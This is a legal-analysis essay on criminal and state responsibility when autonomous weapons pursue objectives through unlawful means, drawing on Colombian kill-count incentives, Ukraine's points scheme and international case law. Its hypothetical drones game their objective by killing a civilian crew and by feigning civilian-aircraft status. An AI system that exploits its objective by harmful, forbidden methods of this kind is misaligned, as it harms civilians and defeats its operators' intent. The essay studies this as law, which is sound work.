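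In June 2026, two retired brigadier generals, Carlos Ovidio Saavedra and Francisco José Ardila, admitted responsibility in a case about 209 killings in Colombia's Meta region. ABC Color's *Dos generales y 25 militares colombianos asumen responsabilidad* (2026) reports that Saavedra admitted pressing commanders for more kills and using phrases that in effect told them to turn to paramilitary groups. Ardila admitted failing in his duty of control and said that the army's incentive system had contributed to the crimes. According to Semana's *Falsos positivos* (2026), a former commander of their brigade confirmed that he had issued a hundred commendations for irregular kills.

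On 19 November 2026 the court named ten retired generals, including Saavedra, as bearing the greatest responsibility for the spread of the killings between 2005 and 2008. It called on seven of them to acknowledge their responsibility. It sent the cases of the other three, Mario Montoya, Óscar González Peña and Luis Roberto Pico, to its own prosecutors because they had repeatedly said they would not acknowledge theirs.

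Montoya commanded the army until November 2008. According to Semana's *JEP envió a Mario Montoya y a dos generales (r)*, the judges found that he had promoted numerical targets, unit rankings, radio programmes and rewards that favoured reported combat deaths over other results. They also found that he knew of complaints about executions and kept up the pressure and incentives. He says he never encouraged crimes and that his subordinates deceived him.

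The case against Montoya is largely about how he measured and rewarded his troops. The court does not need to show that he picked a victim or ordered a murder. Holding a commander responsible for the incentives he set is a newer approach, and no contested trial of a general has yet tested it. The court's case against Carlos Quiroga, the army's former inspector general, is closer to the familiar rule that a superior must act to stop crimes he knows about, because the judges say he failed to use his office to do so. If subordinates did deceive Montoya, the complaints become the crucial evidence, because a commander who believes false reports has done much less wrong than one who has reason to doubt them and keeps rewarding them.

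### Ukraine's points

Ukraine has deliberately and publicly adopted a kill metric. Under its ePoints scheme, drone units film their strikes and send the videos to government experts, who confirm the hits and award points. Units spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency behind the scheme, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "The more you destroy, the more you receive." The scheme's objective is to weaken Russia's forces by supplying the units that use drones best, and its proxy is the number of confirmed hits, weighted by type.

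The government changes the weights regularly. A Euromaidan Press summary of *Politico*'s reporting gives the April 2025 values, and a MEXC repost of *Business Insider* figures gives the June 2025 values.

| Target | Points in April 2025 | Points in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 6 | 12 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 8 |
| Mobile rocket launcher destroyed | Up to 50 | 10 |
| Drone pilot wounded | Not reported | 15 |
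| Drone pilot killed | Not reported | 25 |

No later full list of point values appears to be public. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine turned combat into currency* still listed a soldier at about six points in 2026, but that is probably the old value. Units can now also earn points for reconnaissance, logistics and evacuating people.

Between April and June, the point value of a tank relative to a soldier fell by 90%. A pilot with one drone might have a 10% chance of destroying a tank and a 30% chance of killing a soldier. In April, attacking the tank would have earned 4 points on average and attacking the soldier 1.8, so a pilot who wanted points would have chosen the tank. In June, the averages were 0.8 and 3.6, so the same pilot would have chosen the soldier. By changing the point values, the government can influence thousands of these decisions without giving an order about any of them.

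Evidence that Ukraine's points scheme changes what drone pilots target is thin. Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, told The Kyiv Independent that the government had raised the points for killing or seriously wounding Russian soldiers about six months earlier and that "it paid off". He put Russian losses in March 2026 at more than 35,300 killed or seriously wounded. But Fedorov runs the scheme, and losses also depend on how often Russia attacks and how many drones Ukraine has. The number of participating units also rose from 95 in August 2025 to 400 in September, according to *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*, so the total credited to the scheme would have grown even if no pilot had changed targets.

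There seems to be no independent study of target choice or false claims under the scheme, and no exploit has been documented. The scheme avoids the worst flaw of the Colombian one because someone other than the unit checks each claim. But the video may leave out legally important facts, such as whether the person hit had been trying to surrender, and reviewers who check only for a kill have no reason to ask.

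The weights could also create an incentive to kill the wounded. If a pilot is worth 15 points wounded and 25 dead, and the government awards the difference, a second strike on a wounded pilot earns 10 points. The law protects wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting. Press reports also describe much larger awards for capturing a soldier alive, which would discourage such strikes. A rise in second strikes on men already lying still would be a warning sign, and the government has the videos that would show it.

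### Soldiers and optimizers

The soldiers who lured men from Medellín to their deaths knew that they were committing murder. They did it for leave, money or promotion, or because they feared their commanders. The drones in the radar case had no such knowledge or motives. In Colombia the courts could start with the men who fired and work up the chain of command, but in the radar case they could start only with the people who chose the objective and launched the drones.

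Because a drone cannot commit a crime, the comparison with a general who answers for his soldiers' crimes has a serious problem under any legal rule that requires a guilty subordinate. The problem matters less to the accusation about incentives. If Montoya did go on rewarding a number after learning how his troops were producing it, that was wrong, and it would also have been wrong if the troops had been machines.

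Montoya's alleged knowledge is a bigger difference. The JEP says that complaints had reached him, whereas nobody had complained about the drones before they killed the crew. The Colombian case is therefore stronger support for blaming a commander who launches the same drones again the following month than for blaming the one who launched them first. The first launch is more like the decision to reward Colombian units for bodies. The generals who made that decision could not have known which villages would suffer, but Vietnam had shown decades earlier what happens when armies offer such rewards. Similarly, the officials who approved "maximize radar silence" could have read about systems that met their objectives in unwelcome ways, even if no such system had yet attacked a repair crew.

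An optimizer may respond to a bad measure more uniformly than an army does. Many Colombian soldiers never took part in these murders, regardless of the rewards their units offered, because they had reasons to refuse that the rankings didn't measure. Every copy of the drones' software, however, would choose the same plan in the same situation. It also wouldn't hide the plan unless hiding it raised its score, so its logs might be more accurate than a battalion's reports.

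The human cases also had warning signs that the radar case lacks. Murdering civilians did not weaken the guerrillas, so the kill counts did not match other evidence from the war. In the Mekong Delta, troops recovered too few weapons for the number of bodies they counted, and in Colombia, reported kills rose as the fighting declined. The radars really did go silent, so the commander would have found no such discrepancy.

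## Court judgments on commanders whose subordinates exceeded broad orders

Armies often give people the kind of order the drones received. In a mission-type order, the commander states the aim and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the means. The practice developed in the Prussian army in the nineteenth century, and the US Army now teaches it as "mission command". A captain ordered to hold a bridge until noon may choose to dig in beside it, raid the far bank or block the road, because he can see things that headquarters can't.

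Broad orders leave many limits unstated. A commander who sends a captain to keep a district's radars silent for a week probably won't tell him to spare civilian repair crews. She doesn't need to, because the law of war binds him directly and his training covered it. If he knowingly kills a civilian crew, he commits a war crime. Prosecutors may accuse her of ordering the crime, or of failing to prevent or punish it.

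### Orders that make a crime likely

Tihomir Blaškić commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia when, on 16 April 1993, Croat troops massacred Muslim civilians in and around the village of Ahmići. Trial judges at the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes court for the former Yugoslavia, found that he had ordered the attack, knowing that some of the units had committed earlier crimes or had criminals in their ranks. They held that anyone who gives an order knowing there is a risk of crimes, and accepts that risk, is guilty of ordering them. In 2000 they sentenced him to 45 years for this and other crimes.

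The appeal judges rejected that standard in ICTY's *Appeals Chamber Judgement in the case the Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaskic* (2004). They reasoned that it would make every commander who issued an order a criminal, because "there is always a possibility that violations could occur". They required that a commander be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will be committed in carrying out the order.

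The ICTY judges gave no figure for a substantial likelihood. Their full judgment compares national laws, which differ. Under Australian High Court rulings, someone who kills without intending death or serious injury is guilty of murder only if they knew that one or the other was probable. German courts can convict someone who saw the result as possible and not completely remote, and came to terms with it.

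Blaškić's lawyers had also argued that he could be guilty only if he had foreseen the crimes in considerable detail. The judges' test refers simply to "a crime". When discussing people who assist crimes, they agreed that a helper need not know which of several likely crimes will follow. A commander therefore has to know that some crime is likely, but probably doesn't have to foresee the exact act.

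This test made a large difference to the outcome. The appeal judges found that Blaškić had a military reason for his order at Ahmići, that new evidence suggested other people had planned the massacre, and that he had taken steps to remove criminals from the ranks. They also overturned his convictions for attacks on three other villages, which the trial judges had based on crimes he could "reasonably have anticipated".

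A fifth attack, on Stari Vitez, is closer to the radar case because the problem was the method of attack. Troops there used improvised weapons called "baby bombs". The appeal judges accepted that Blaškić had ordered the attack, but found no proof that he had known his men were likely to use these weapons against civilians. They cut his sentence to nine years.

### Failing to prevent or punish

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish her subordinates' crimes, even if she never ordered them. Courts have disagreed about how much she must know.

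The harshest precedent is the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944. Japanese troops killed civilians in enormous numbers, especially in Manila in February 1945. Yamashita said he had neither ordered nor known of the killings. He had told his forces to leave Manila, and American attacks had broken much of his communication with them. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control his troops, without clearly finding that he knew what they were doing. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces had disrupted Yamashita's command and then blamed him for the disruption. The Americans hanged him in February 1946.

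About 25 years later, an American court-martial applied a much more lenient standard to one of its own officers. In March 1968 Captain Ernest Medina's company killed several hundred civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai. He had told his men to expect an enemy battalion and to destroy the village, and witnesses disagreed about whether he had also told them to kill women and children. In 1971 the judge instructed the jury that Medina's presence near the village was not enough to make him responsible for the killings. He was responsible only if he actually knew that his men were committing them, or were about to, and wrongfully failed to act. The jury acquitted him.

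Under the standard of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a commander is liable if she had information that would have put her on notice of crimes by her subordinates. In Blaškić's case, the appeal judges held that neglecting a duty to seek out such information is not enough to make a commander liable, and warned against describing command responsibility as negligence.

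The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), goes further. Article 28 makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under her effective command and control if three conditions are met. The crimes must have resulted from her failure to control the forces properly. She must have known, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. And she must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation. The test for civilian superiors is more lenient, requiring that they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

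The court's best-known case on Article 28 did not settle what "should have known" means. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, sent about 1,500 fighters to the Central African Republic in 2002 to support its president, and they murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 the trial judges found that Bemba had actually known of the crimes and done too little about them, and they sentenced him to 18 years. The appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it is to investigate troops in a foreign country from a distance.

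### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The person who commits a war crime must also have a particular state of mind, which under Article 30 of the Rome Statute is generally intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". For the war crime of attacking civilians, Article 8 separately requires that the attacker direct the attack at them "intentionally".

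Lawyers disagree about whether Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the dispute. Many scholars conclude that Article 30 excludes recklessness. Additional Protocol I instead requires the attacker to act "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary and international tribunals read as including recklessness, though this too remains contested. The same launch could therefore be a war crime under the Protocol but not at the ICC. The Protocol is narrower in one respect, because it requires that this kind of attack cause death or serious injury, and the Rome Statute doesn't.

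Negligence, or failing to see a risthat one should have seen, is not enough to establish a war crime under either treaty. Failing to take the precautions that Article 57 of the Protocol requires is not a war crime in itself, although it may help to prove intent. A commander who launches a weapon she doesn't understand can therefore break the law of war without committing an international crime.

### The radar case in court

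If the commander told an operator to launch the drones, a prosecutor who charged her with ordering a crime would have to show that she had authority over the operator, that her order had a direct and substantial effect on the crime, and that she knew a crime was substantially likely. The authority and the effect are easy to prove, but her knowledge is not, because she had never thought that the drones might target civilians. She knew that they might hit someone by mistake, but that is true of most weapons, and the Blaškić appeal judges held that being aware of some risk is not enough.

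Case Matrix Network, which collects rulings on international crimes, quotes an appeal judgment that defines ordering as making "another person" commit an offence. Neither the operator nor the commander foresaw that the drones would kill the crew, so he committed no crime that she could have ordered. A prosecutor would do better to treat the drones as her weapon and charge her with attacking the crew herself, but that charge also fails because she neither meant to attack civilians nor knew that it would happen. Even if recklessness is enough for a conviction, she must have seen the risk and accepted it.

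Better information could change this. Suppose engineers had told her that the drones would choose an unlawful attack in 5% of missions, as in the earlier example of the faster computer. A court might well decide that 5% is not a substantial likelihood. But if she launched them every week for a year and the missions were independent, the chance of at least one such attack would be 93%. A single standing order for the whole year would therefore be unlawful under the Blaškić test, even though each weekly order might be lawful.

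Command responsibility would apply only if the drones counted as forces under her control. If they did, the result would depend on what she had learned before the launch.

| Test | First launch, no warning | First launch, after a reviewer warned that the drones may attack anyone who keeps a radar running | Second launch, after the logs showed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medina: actual knowledge | No | No | Probably |
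| ICTY: information that puts her on notice | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Article 28: should have known | Arguable | Probably | Yes |
| Ordering: aware of a substantial likelihood | No | Probably not | Probably, if nothing had changed |

The Article 28 result in the first column depends on how much a commander must find out for herself. Bo and colleagues report that some lawyers want users to understand how such a weapon works internally, while others ask only that they know its likely effects in the planned attack. They add that a user may normally rely on the people who tested the weapon. If the commander had gone beyond a use approved in the drones' manual, that would be evidence against her.

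Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, two international lawyers whom Bo and colleagues quote, think a commander has effective control of an autonomous weapon if she monitors it in real time and can correct it or switch it off. A commander whose drones were out of contact for most of a week would fail this test, so she could escape liability because she had let them go. Yamashita's judges accepted no such excuse, though Bemba's appeal judges made some allowance for distance. It would be better to assess her control at launch, when she could still set limits or keep the drones on the ground.

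### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Unlike the drones, the captain with the same mission has a duty to refuse an unlawful method, can be punished by a court, and can commit a crime for which his commander may be held responsible.

The captain's duty to refuse gives the commander a defence. She can say that she trusted him to obey the law, which is a good answer unless she had reason to doubt him. General Montoya makes a similar argument when he says that his soldiers deceived him. The commander in the radar case cannot use this defence, because her drones had no duty to refuse anything and had only the limits she included in their objective. Giving a broad order to a machine is therefore a more serious fault than giving one to a captain. This strengthens the moral case for holding her responsible, but her criminal guilt is a separate question.

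Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that a commander answers in criminal law for her subordinates' crimes, so if nobody involved in programming or operating an autonomous weapon had the necessary state of mind, there is no crime for her to answer for. According to Heller, nearly all scholars agree that a weapon can't be a subordinate in this sense. Bo and colleagues, however, cite Neha Jain for the view that a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon resembles her relationship with a soldier. If courts accepted that view, they would still have to explain how a weapon could have intent. They could instead drop the requirement of a guilty subordinate, but it would be unfair to apply this new rule to a commander who acted before it existed.

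The duty to punish is also hard to apply to autonomous weapons. The commander could ground the drones, preserve their logs and report the attack, much as Blaškić asked for an investigation after Ahmići. Those steps would help prevent another attack but would not punish anyone.

### Comparison with human mistakes

Heller doesn't think this result is a reason to ban autonomous weapons, because he thinks a gap in responsibility matters only if it is wider than the one that already exists with human soldiers. A bombardier is not a criminal if an unexpected wind carries his bombs into a village. A soldier who attacks an ambulance in the honest belief that it is a tank commits no war crime, however careless he was.

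This is a good answer for weapons that misidentify their targets, but a poor one for the radar case. There, the drones' cameras correctly classified the crew as civilians, and the drones attacked them anyway. A soldier who knowingly did the same would be guilty of murder. Heller's examples are all accidents or mistakes of fact, which leave nobody guilty whether a person or a machine is involved. In the radar case, replacing the soldier with a machine removes a person who would have been guilty.

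Heller considers weapons of this kind, quoting Jain's observation that an autonomous weapon can "adapt the means and methods it uses to achieve programmer-designed ends", so its programmers can't fully predict it. He accepts that nobody would be criminally responsible for the first unforeseeable attack, but adds that an operator who kept using the weapon afterwards could hardly claim ignorance. That is persuasive, but only if the operator learns what happened. If the drones report only minutes of radar silence, a commander could launch them many times without being on notice of anything unlawful.

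Bo denies that the existing gap is inevitable. She thinks that calling a civilian death a mistake often hides failures by a chain of people, each of whom can blame another. When she wrote in 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system, so she could only predict what courts would do. She expects them to pay more attention to failures to supervise and to the risks people knowingly took. That would cover a commander who ignored a warning, but not one who had no warning, unless legislators made negligence a crime.

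Bo and colleagues note that some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others treat careless use of a weapon as a disciplinary matter. In the United States, ordinary military law on negligent killing might apply, and Medina's court-martial considered a manslaughter charge. Negligence is probably the most realistic basis for a criminal case against the commander. A prosecutor would have to show that a reasonably careful officer would have asked what else the drones might do to keep the radars silent. The commander could reply that the weapon had passed its review and that nobody had told her to ask.

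Bo also warns against blaming whoever was nearest to the machine. In some aviation accidents, investigators concentrated on the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the flying. The people who know most about the drones may be their engineers. In an example from Heller, a programmer knows that a weapon can't tell police uniforms from military ones, but the officer who launches it doesn't know this, and it kills a group of policemen. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

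This fits awkwardly with his argument about command responsibility, because the officer committed no crime for the programmer to assist. Another obstacle at the ICC is Article 25 of the Rome Statute, which requires an assistant to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. An engineer who saw the drones kill a repair crew in a simulation and kept quiet to protect a contract would have known far more than the commander, but it would be hard to show that he wanted the crew dead.

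## Effective methods of attack that the law forbids

Even if the commander is not convicted, the attack on the repair crew was plainly unlawful. Other forbidden methods are harder to classify because the law defines several of them partly by what someone meant to do. When a weapon arrives at one of these methods by itself, it can be unclear whether anyone has broken the rule.

An optimizer may well find these forbidden methods because they work. They succeed when people on the other side are restrained, trusting or afraid. Defenders spare an aircraft they take for an airliner, gunners hold their fire when families are standing beside the target, and frightened workers stay at home. An optimizer can exploit these responses without representing the reasons for them.

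Most of the harm comes later and falls on others. Soldiers who have once mistaken a bomber for an airliner may start shooting at airliners, but a score that covers only one week in one district doesn't count that harm. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese describe the bans as a long-term bargain in *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy. They argue that people accepted limits on useful tricks because unlimited treachery would leave everyone worse off. They warn that an AI system that pursues only short-term gains could follow this reasoning "only half-way".

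### Perfidy and lawful ruses

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) divides perfidy into three elements. There must be an identifiable act, and it must invite the enemy to believe that the law protects him or obliges him to protect the person he is facing. The attacker must also intend to betray that belief, although it is unclear in law whether to judge this objectively or by the attacker's own state of mind.

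Article 37 also requires that someone be killed, injured or captured, so a false surrender that ends with the destruction of an empty radar truck does not breach it. Whether capture should count is disputed. The Protocol includes it, but the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Rome Statute mention only killing and wounding. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, which suggests that the law may allow such deception for taking prisoners.

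The law forbids false surrender because soldiers who can't trust a white flag will shoot people who really are surrendering. Corn (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, says that one of the law's most fundamental aims is to reduce the risk of deliberate attacks on civilians and other protected people, and he argues for punishing attempted perfidy as a deterrent. That would cover a false surrender that killed nobody, but an attempt also requires intent, so it would not cover a tactic that a machine discovered by itself.

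Article 37 expressly permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Ruses differ from perfidy in what the enemy comes to believe. Henderson and colleagues find no rule against disguising a drone as a bird, because birds have no special protection. An enemy who ignores the drone has misidentified it, but has not relied on the law. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* similarly treats most countermeasures as lawful ruses, with perfidy and human shielding as exceptions.

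A drone's score would not normally distinguish between an approach that defenders fail to notice and one in which they see the drone but choose not to attack it. If the score counts only whether the drone gets through, both earn the same.

Some deceptions are neither perfidy nor clearly lawful. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that current law therefore fails in its purpose of stopping people from abusing legal protection.

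### A drone that moves like a civilian aircraft

In a second invented case, a drone is assigned to destroy air-defence batteries. When it flies straight towards them, it gets through 30% of the time. Over many missions it learns that defenders hold their fire when it moves like a civilian aircraft, and it then gets through 90% of the time. It approaches a battery this way and kills the soldiers operating it, who are lawful targets. Nobody told the drone to imitate a civilian aircraft or knew that it did.

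The soldiers' deaths satisfy the result requirement. It is less certain that the drone's movement invites confidence in the legal sense, since the drone showed no false emblem. Lawyers disagree about whether disguising military equipment as a civilian object is perfidy. After reports that a bomb in an apparently civilian vehicle had killed the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus in 2008, Heller argued that it is not, and the lawyer Rogier Bartels argued that it is. Henderson and colleagues would ask whether the attacker deliberately tried to invite confidence or only tried to profit from the enemy's poor observation. The drone's whole advantage came from defenders who saw it and spared it, which is closer to inviting confidence.

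The defenders might also have left the decision to a computer. In *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, Velenczei (2025) reads "confidence" and "belief" strictly and argues that, because a machine has neither, perfidy against one is very difficult to establish, if it is possible at all. She took a different approach with Samuel White and Kwik in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). They would ask only whether the signal led the system to hold back as the law requires. Otherwise, they argue, armed forces would face a "compliance paradox", in which the system that best respects legal protection is the easiest to exploit. This is the better reading, because a defending computer that spares civilian aircraft is carrying out its operators' decision to obey the law.

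That leaves intent, and there are three ways to deal with it.

On the narrowest reading, perfidy requires human intent, so the drone's first attack does not breach Article 37. White and colleagues limit their own definition to deliberate conduct by a system's designers or operators, and leave open what the law should do about treachery that a system discovers unprompted.

The drone itself arguably had something like an intention. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes Ward and colleagues' definition, under which a system intends an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose one policy over another. The test is whether it would still prefer that policy if the outcome were certain anyway. If the defenders were certain to hold their fire, a straight approach would work just as well, so by this test the drone intended their restraint. It is harder to say whether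 the drone intended them to believe that the law protected it, since its model may represent their gunfire but not their beliefs. The paper also considers whether a system's design shows intent, but the drone's designers never planned to exploit legal protection.

White and colleagues accept that a machine can be the victim of perfidy, but not that it can commit perfidy. The two cases differ because the defenders' computer applies its operators' choice to spare civilian aircraft, whereas nobody on the attacking side chose to deceive. Even if the drone's search counted as an intention, it would be unclear whose intention it was.

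Under the second reading, the intent is that of a commander who learns of the pattern and launches the drone again. If she relies on the defenders' restraint, her use of the weapon is as deliberate as putting a soldier in civilian clothes. If she only fails to have the behaviour removed, she knows the deception will happen but may not want it, and lawyers could dispute whether that is intent to betray. The stronger view is that it is, because she has chosen a weapon that she knows gets past defenders by feigning protected status.

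This reading can take effect too late. If 200 drones share the software, each flies once a day, and analysts need a week to notice the pattern, the drones will have flown 1,400 missions by then. The reading also gives commanders a reason not to look for such patterns. White and colleagues expect states to describe deliberate treachery as an accidental result of the system's learning, and think that checking the claim will probably require access to the system and knowledge of earlier design choices.

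On the third reading, the state has broken the law whatever anyone intended. Article 37 is hard to read this way because it makes intent part of the definition, but other rules may apply. Henderson and colleagues hold that a military aircraft, crewed or not, must carry marks of its nationality and military character before it may lawfully attack. Warships may fly a false flag until they open fire, but aircraft have no such exception. The state breached this rule, whatever its purpose, if the drone had no marks, but complied with it if the drone had correct marks that nobody could see from the ground.

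Article 57 of the Protocol also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. A drone that makes defenders suspicious of real civilian aircraft could breach this duty by putting their passengers at risk. This argument is plausible but new, since lawyers usually apply the duty to harm that an armed force itself causes.

If the drone had sent out a red cross signal, the answer would be simpler, because Article 38 forbids improper use of that emblem and Kwik and Wiese conclude that operators' ignorance is no excuse. They imagine a program that defends a military computer network and aims to minimize successful attacks. It might learn that attackers tend to avoid the ICRC's systems, and then disguise its own network as one of them. This would not be perfidy if nobody came to harm, but it would still breach Article 38. Disguising the network as an ordinary civilian one seems permissible if the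 program only defends. For certain other signs, including the flag of truce, Article 38 forbids only "deliberate" misuse.

### Human shields

Article 51(7) forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to make a place or a military operation immune from attack. *Addressing the use of human shields*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, explains that the method works because an opponent who holds back may have to take greater risks to defeat the target another way, while one who attacks may kill too many civilians and break the law himself. The law bans the method because it endangers the civilians, who sometimes don't know they are being used as shields.

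Schmitt's *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law* describes an older form of human shielding, in which armies put prominent civilians on trains in occupied territory. An autonomous weapon is more likely to move close to civilians than to move them. Suppose drones that land between attacks learn that they survive longer beside blocks of flats than in open fields. The wording of Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I could cover that, since it refers to civilians' presence as well as their movements. But *Rule 97. Human Shields*, from the ICRC's study of customary law, concludes that shielding requires intentionally placing civilians and military objectives together, with "the specific intent" of preventing an attack. Nobody would have had that intent when the drones first landed beside the flats.

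A separate duty partly fills the gap. Whatever their purpose, armed forces must take feasible precautions to keep civilians and military objectives apart. A commander could meet this duty by giving the drones a list of places to land, so she would find it hard to claim that no precaution was feasible.

### Wounded and surrendering soldiers

Article 41 forbids attacking anyone who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is incapacitated by wounds or sickness, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. Such people are no longer a danger, and soldiers who expect to be killed if they surrender will fight to the end. An objective that rewards putting enemy soldiers out of action for a month could still favour killing a wounded soldier, because he might recover sooner.

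This article's wording better fits a method that an optimizer discovers. It protects a person whom the attacker recognizes, or "in the circumstances" should recognize, as out of the fight. If the drone's camera showed a man with his hands up, a court could ask what a reasonable observer would have seen, even though nobody was watching. The case is harder if the drone's sensors can't detect surrender at all. The fault then lies in sending it where soldiers might surrender.

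Article 40 of Additional Protocol I also forbids ordering that there be no survivors, threatening this, or fighting on that basis. A force that knowingly uses a weapon that can't spare anyone comes close to fighting on that basis, though the phrase was written to cover a policy of leaving no survivors, not a weapon's technical limits.

### Terror and starvation

Article 51(2) bans acts or threats of violence whose "primary purpose" is to spread terror among civilians. Killing the repair crew worked through terror, since the silence lasted until other crews dared to come to work. But the drones' purpose, if they had one, was to keep that silence, and terror was the means. A prosecutor doesn't need the terror rule in this case, because the same paragraph forbids making civilians the object of attack.

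The drones might never fire at a civilian but learn that repeated low flights over the electricity company's depot keep the workers at home. A human commander who ordered those flights to frighten the workers would probably be making a forbidden threat. If the drones found the tactic themselves, nobody would have had that purpose, and there might be no physical injury to bring the flights under another rule.

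Article 54 of Additional Protocol I forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare. It also forbids destroying things they need to survive, such as crops and waterworks, "for the specific purpose" of denying them sustenance. The ban applies whatever the motive, whether an army wants people to die or only to leave. It protects people who would suffer the effects even if they stayed away from the fighting.

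The law's reliance on purpose is again a weakness. Colijn and Podar imagine a learning weapon that causes a humanitarian crisis nobody sought. In the radar case, the substation might also power the district's water pumps. The drones destroyed it to silence radars, not to deny anyone water, so Article 54's ban on denying sustenance probably doesn't apply. The proportionality rule still applies if the commander could have expected the lack of water to cause illness and deaths.

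Article 54 allows an army to attack food or water supplies that directly support military action, unless the attack may be expected to leave civilians so short of food or water that they starve or have to move. This limit depends on foreseeable effects, and it would apply to a plan that a machine proposed.

### Purpose, effect and lawful targets

The bans differ in how well they cover methods that no person intended, and in whether a filter that checks only each target's legal status would prevent violations.

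| Method | What the ban depends on | Breach if no person intended it? | Would a target filter stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfidy | Intent to betray confidence | Doubtful | No, the deceived soldiers are lawful targets |
| Misuse of the red cross emblem | The use itself | Yes | No |
| Human shields | Intent to prevent an attack | Doubtful, but the duty to keep civilians apart may apply | No, the drones are only waiting |
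| Attacking the wounded or surrendering | What the attacker should recognize | Probably | Only if it detects injury and surrender |
| Terror | Primary purpose | Doubtful, unless civilians were the target | Not if the target is lawful or the drones only threaten |
| Starvation | Purpose, with one limit based on expected effects | In part | Not if the object also serves the enemy's forces |

The proportionality rule can't fill all these gaps, because it covers deaths, injuries and damage but not fear or the loss of trust in a signal. It is also hard to apply if the enemy later shoots down an airliner because a drone once imitated one, since the passengers' deaths are a remote consequence of the imitation and the enemy fired the missile.

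There is good reason to keep intent in the definition of perfidy, because without it an attacker could breach Article 37 whenever a nervous or careless defender took a camouflaged vehicle for an ambulance, and lawful ruses would become risky. But a trick does the same damage to trust whether a general planned it or a program generated it. A compromise would make a force responsible once it had reason to know what its weapon was doing, and require it to examine the logs. White and colleagues ask which standard of foreseeability or recklessness to apply, but don't answer the question.

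In the meantime, engineers can restrict the weapon's own conduct as well as its targets. Kwik and Wiese suggest training network defences not to imitate particular identities, and the ICRC is developing a digital emblem whose authenticity computers can check. Movement is harder to regulate, since every aircraft moves somewhat like some other aircraft. Reviewers could instead run the drone in a simulation against defenders who fire at everything they detect. Hiding would still help it there, but feigning protected status would not, so a lawyer would need to examine any tactic that lost its advantage. The test would also flag the drone disguised as a bird, although that disguise seems to be lawful, so the lawyer would still have to ask why real defenders had let it pass.

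## State responsibility and liability without fault

A state may be responsible for an attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Its responsibility is a duty to other states, not a punishment. It must stop the unlawful conduct, offer assurances against repetition if circumstances require them, and repair the harm. Writers on autonomous weapons have mostly asked which person to blame, and Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, calls state responsibility "relatively underexplored". State responsibility may matter more than individual blame to the repair crew's families, since the commander could hardly compensate them herself.

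### Whose acts count as the state's

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, completed a set of articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as customary law. Under them, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The articles themselves don't require fault, as Bo and colleagues explain, so whether fault matters depends on the obligation.

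A soldier's conduct is simple to attribute to the state. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. Under Article 7, the state is responsible for organs acting in their official capacity even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces, without mentioning official capacity, and liable to pay compensation if the case demands it.

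If the commander had given the radar mission to a captain with orders to spare civilians, and the captain had killed the crew anyway, the state would be responsible because the captain's act would be the state's act. It would be a deliberate attack on the crew because the captain knew they were civilians, even if nobody above him had known.

The drones are not members of the armed forces, so lawyers look for a human act to attribute to the state. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, identifies the launch as that act. The commander is an organ of the state, so her decision to use the drones is the state's conduct. Under Article 7, this would be true even if she had ignored a condition that the weapons reviewer set. The state is also responsible for the actions of the officials who approved the drones. A private contractor's engineers are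 not usually state organs, but the officials who accepted their work are.

### Result or reasonable conduct

It is harder to show that the state breached an obligation, because lawyers disagree about whether the duty of distinction depends on the result of the attack or on how the attackers behaved.

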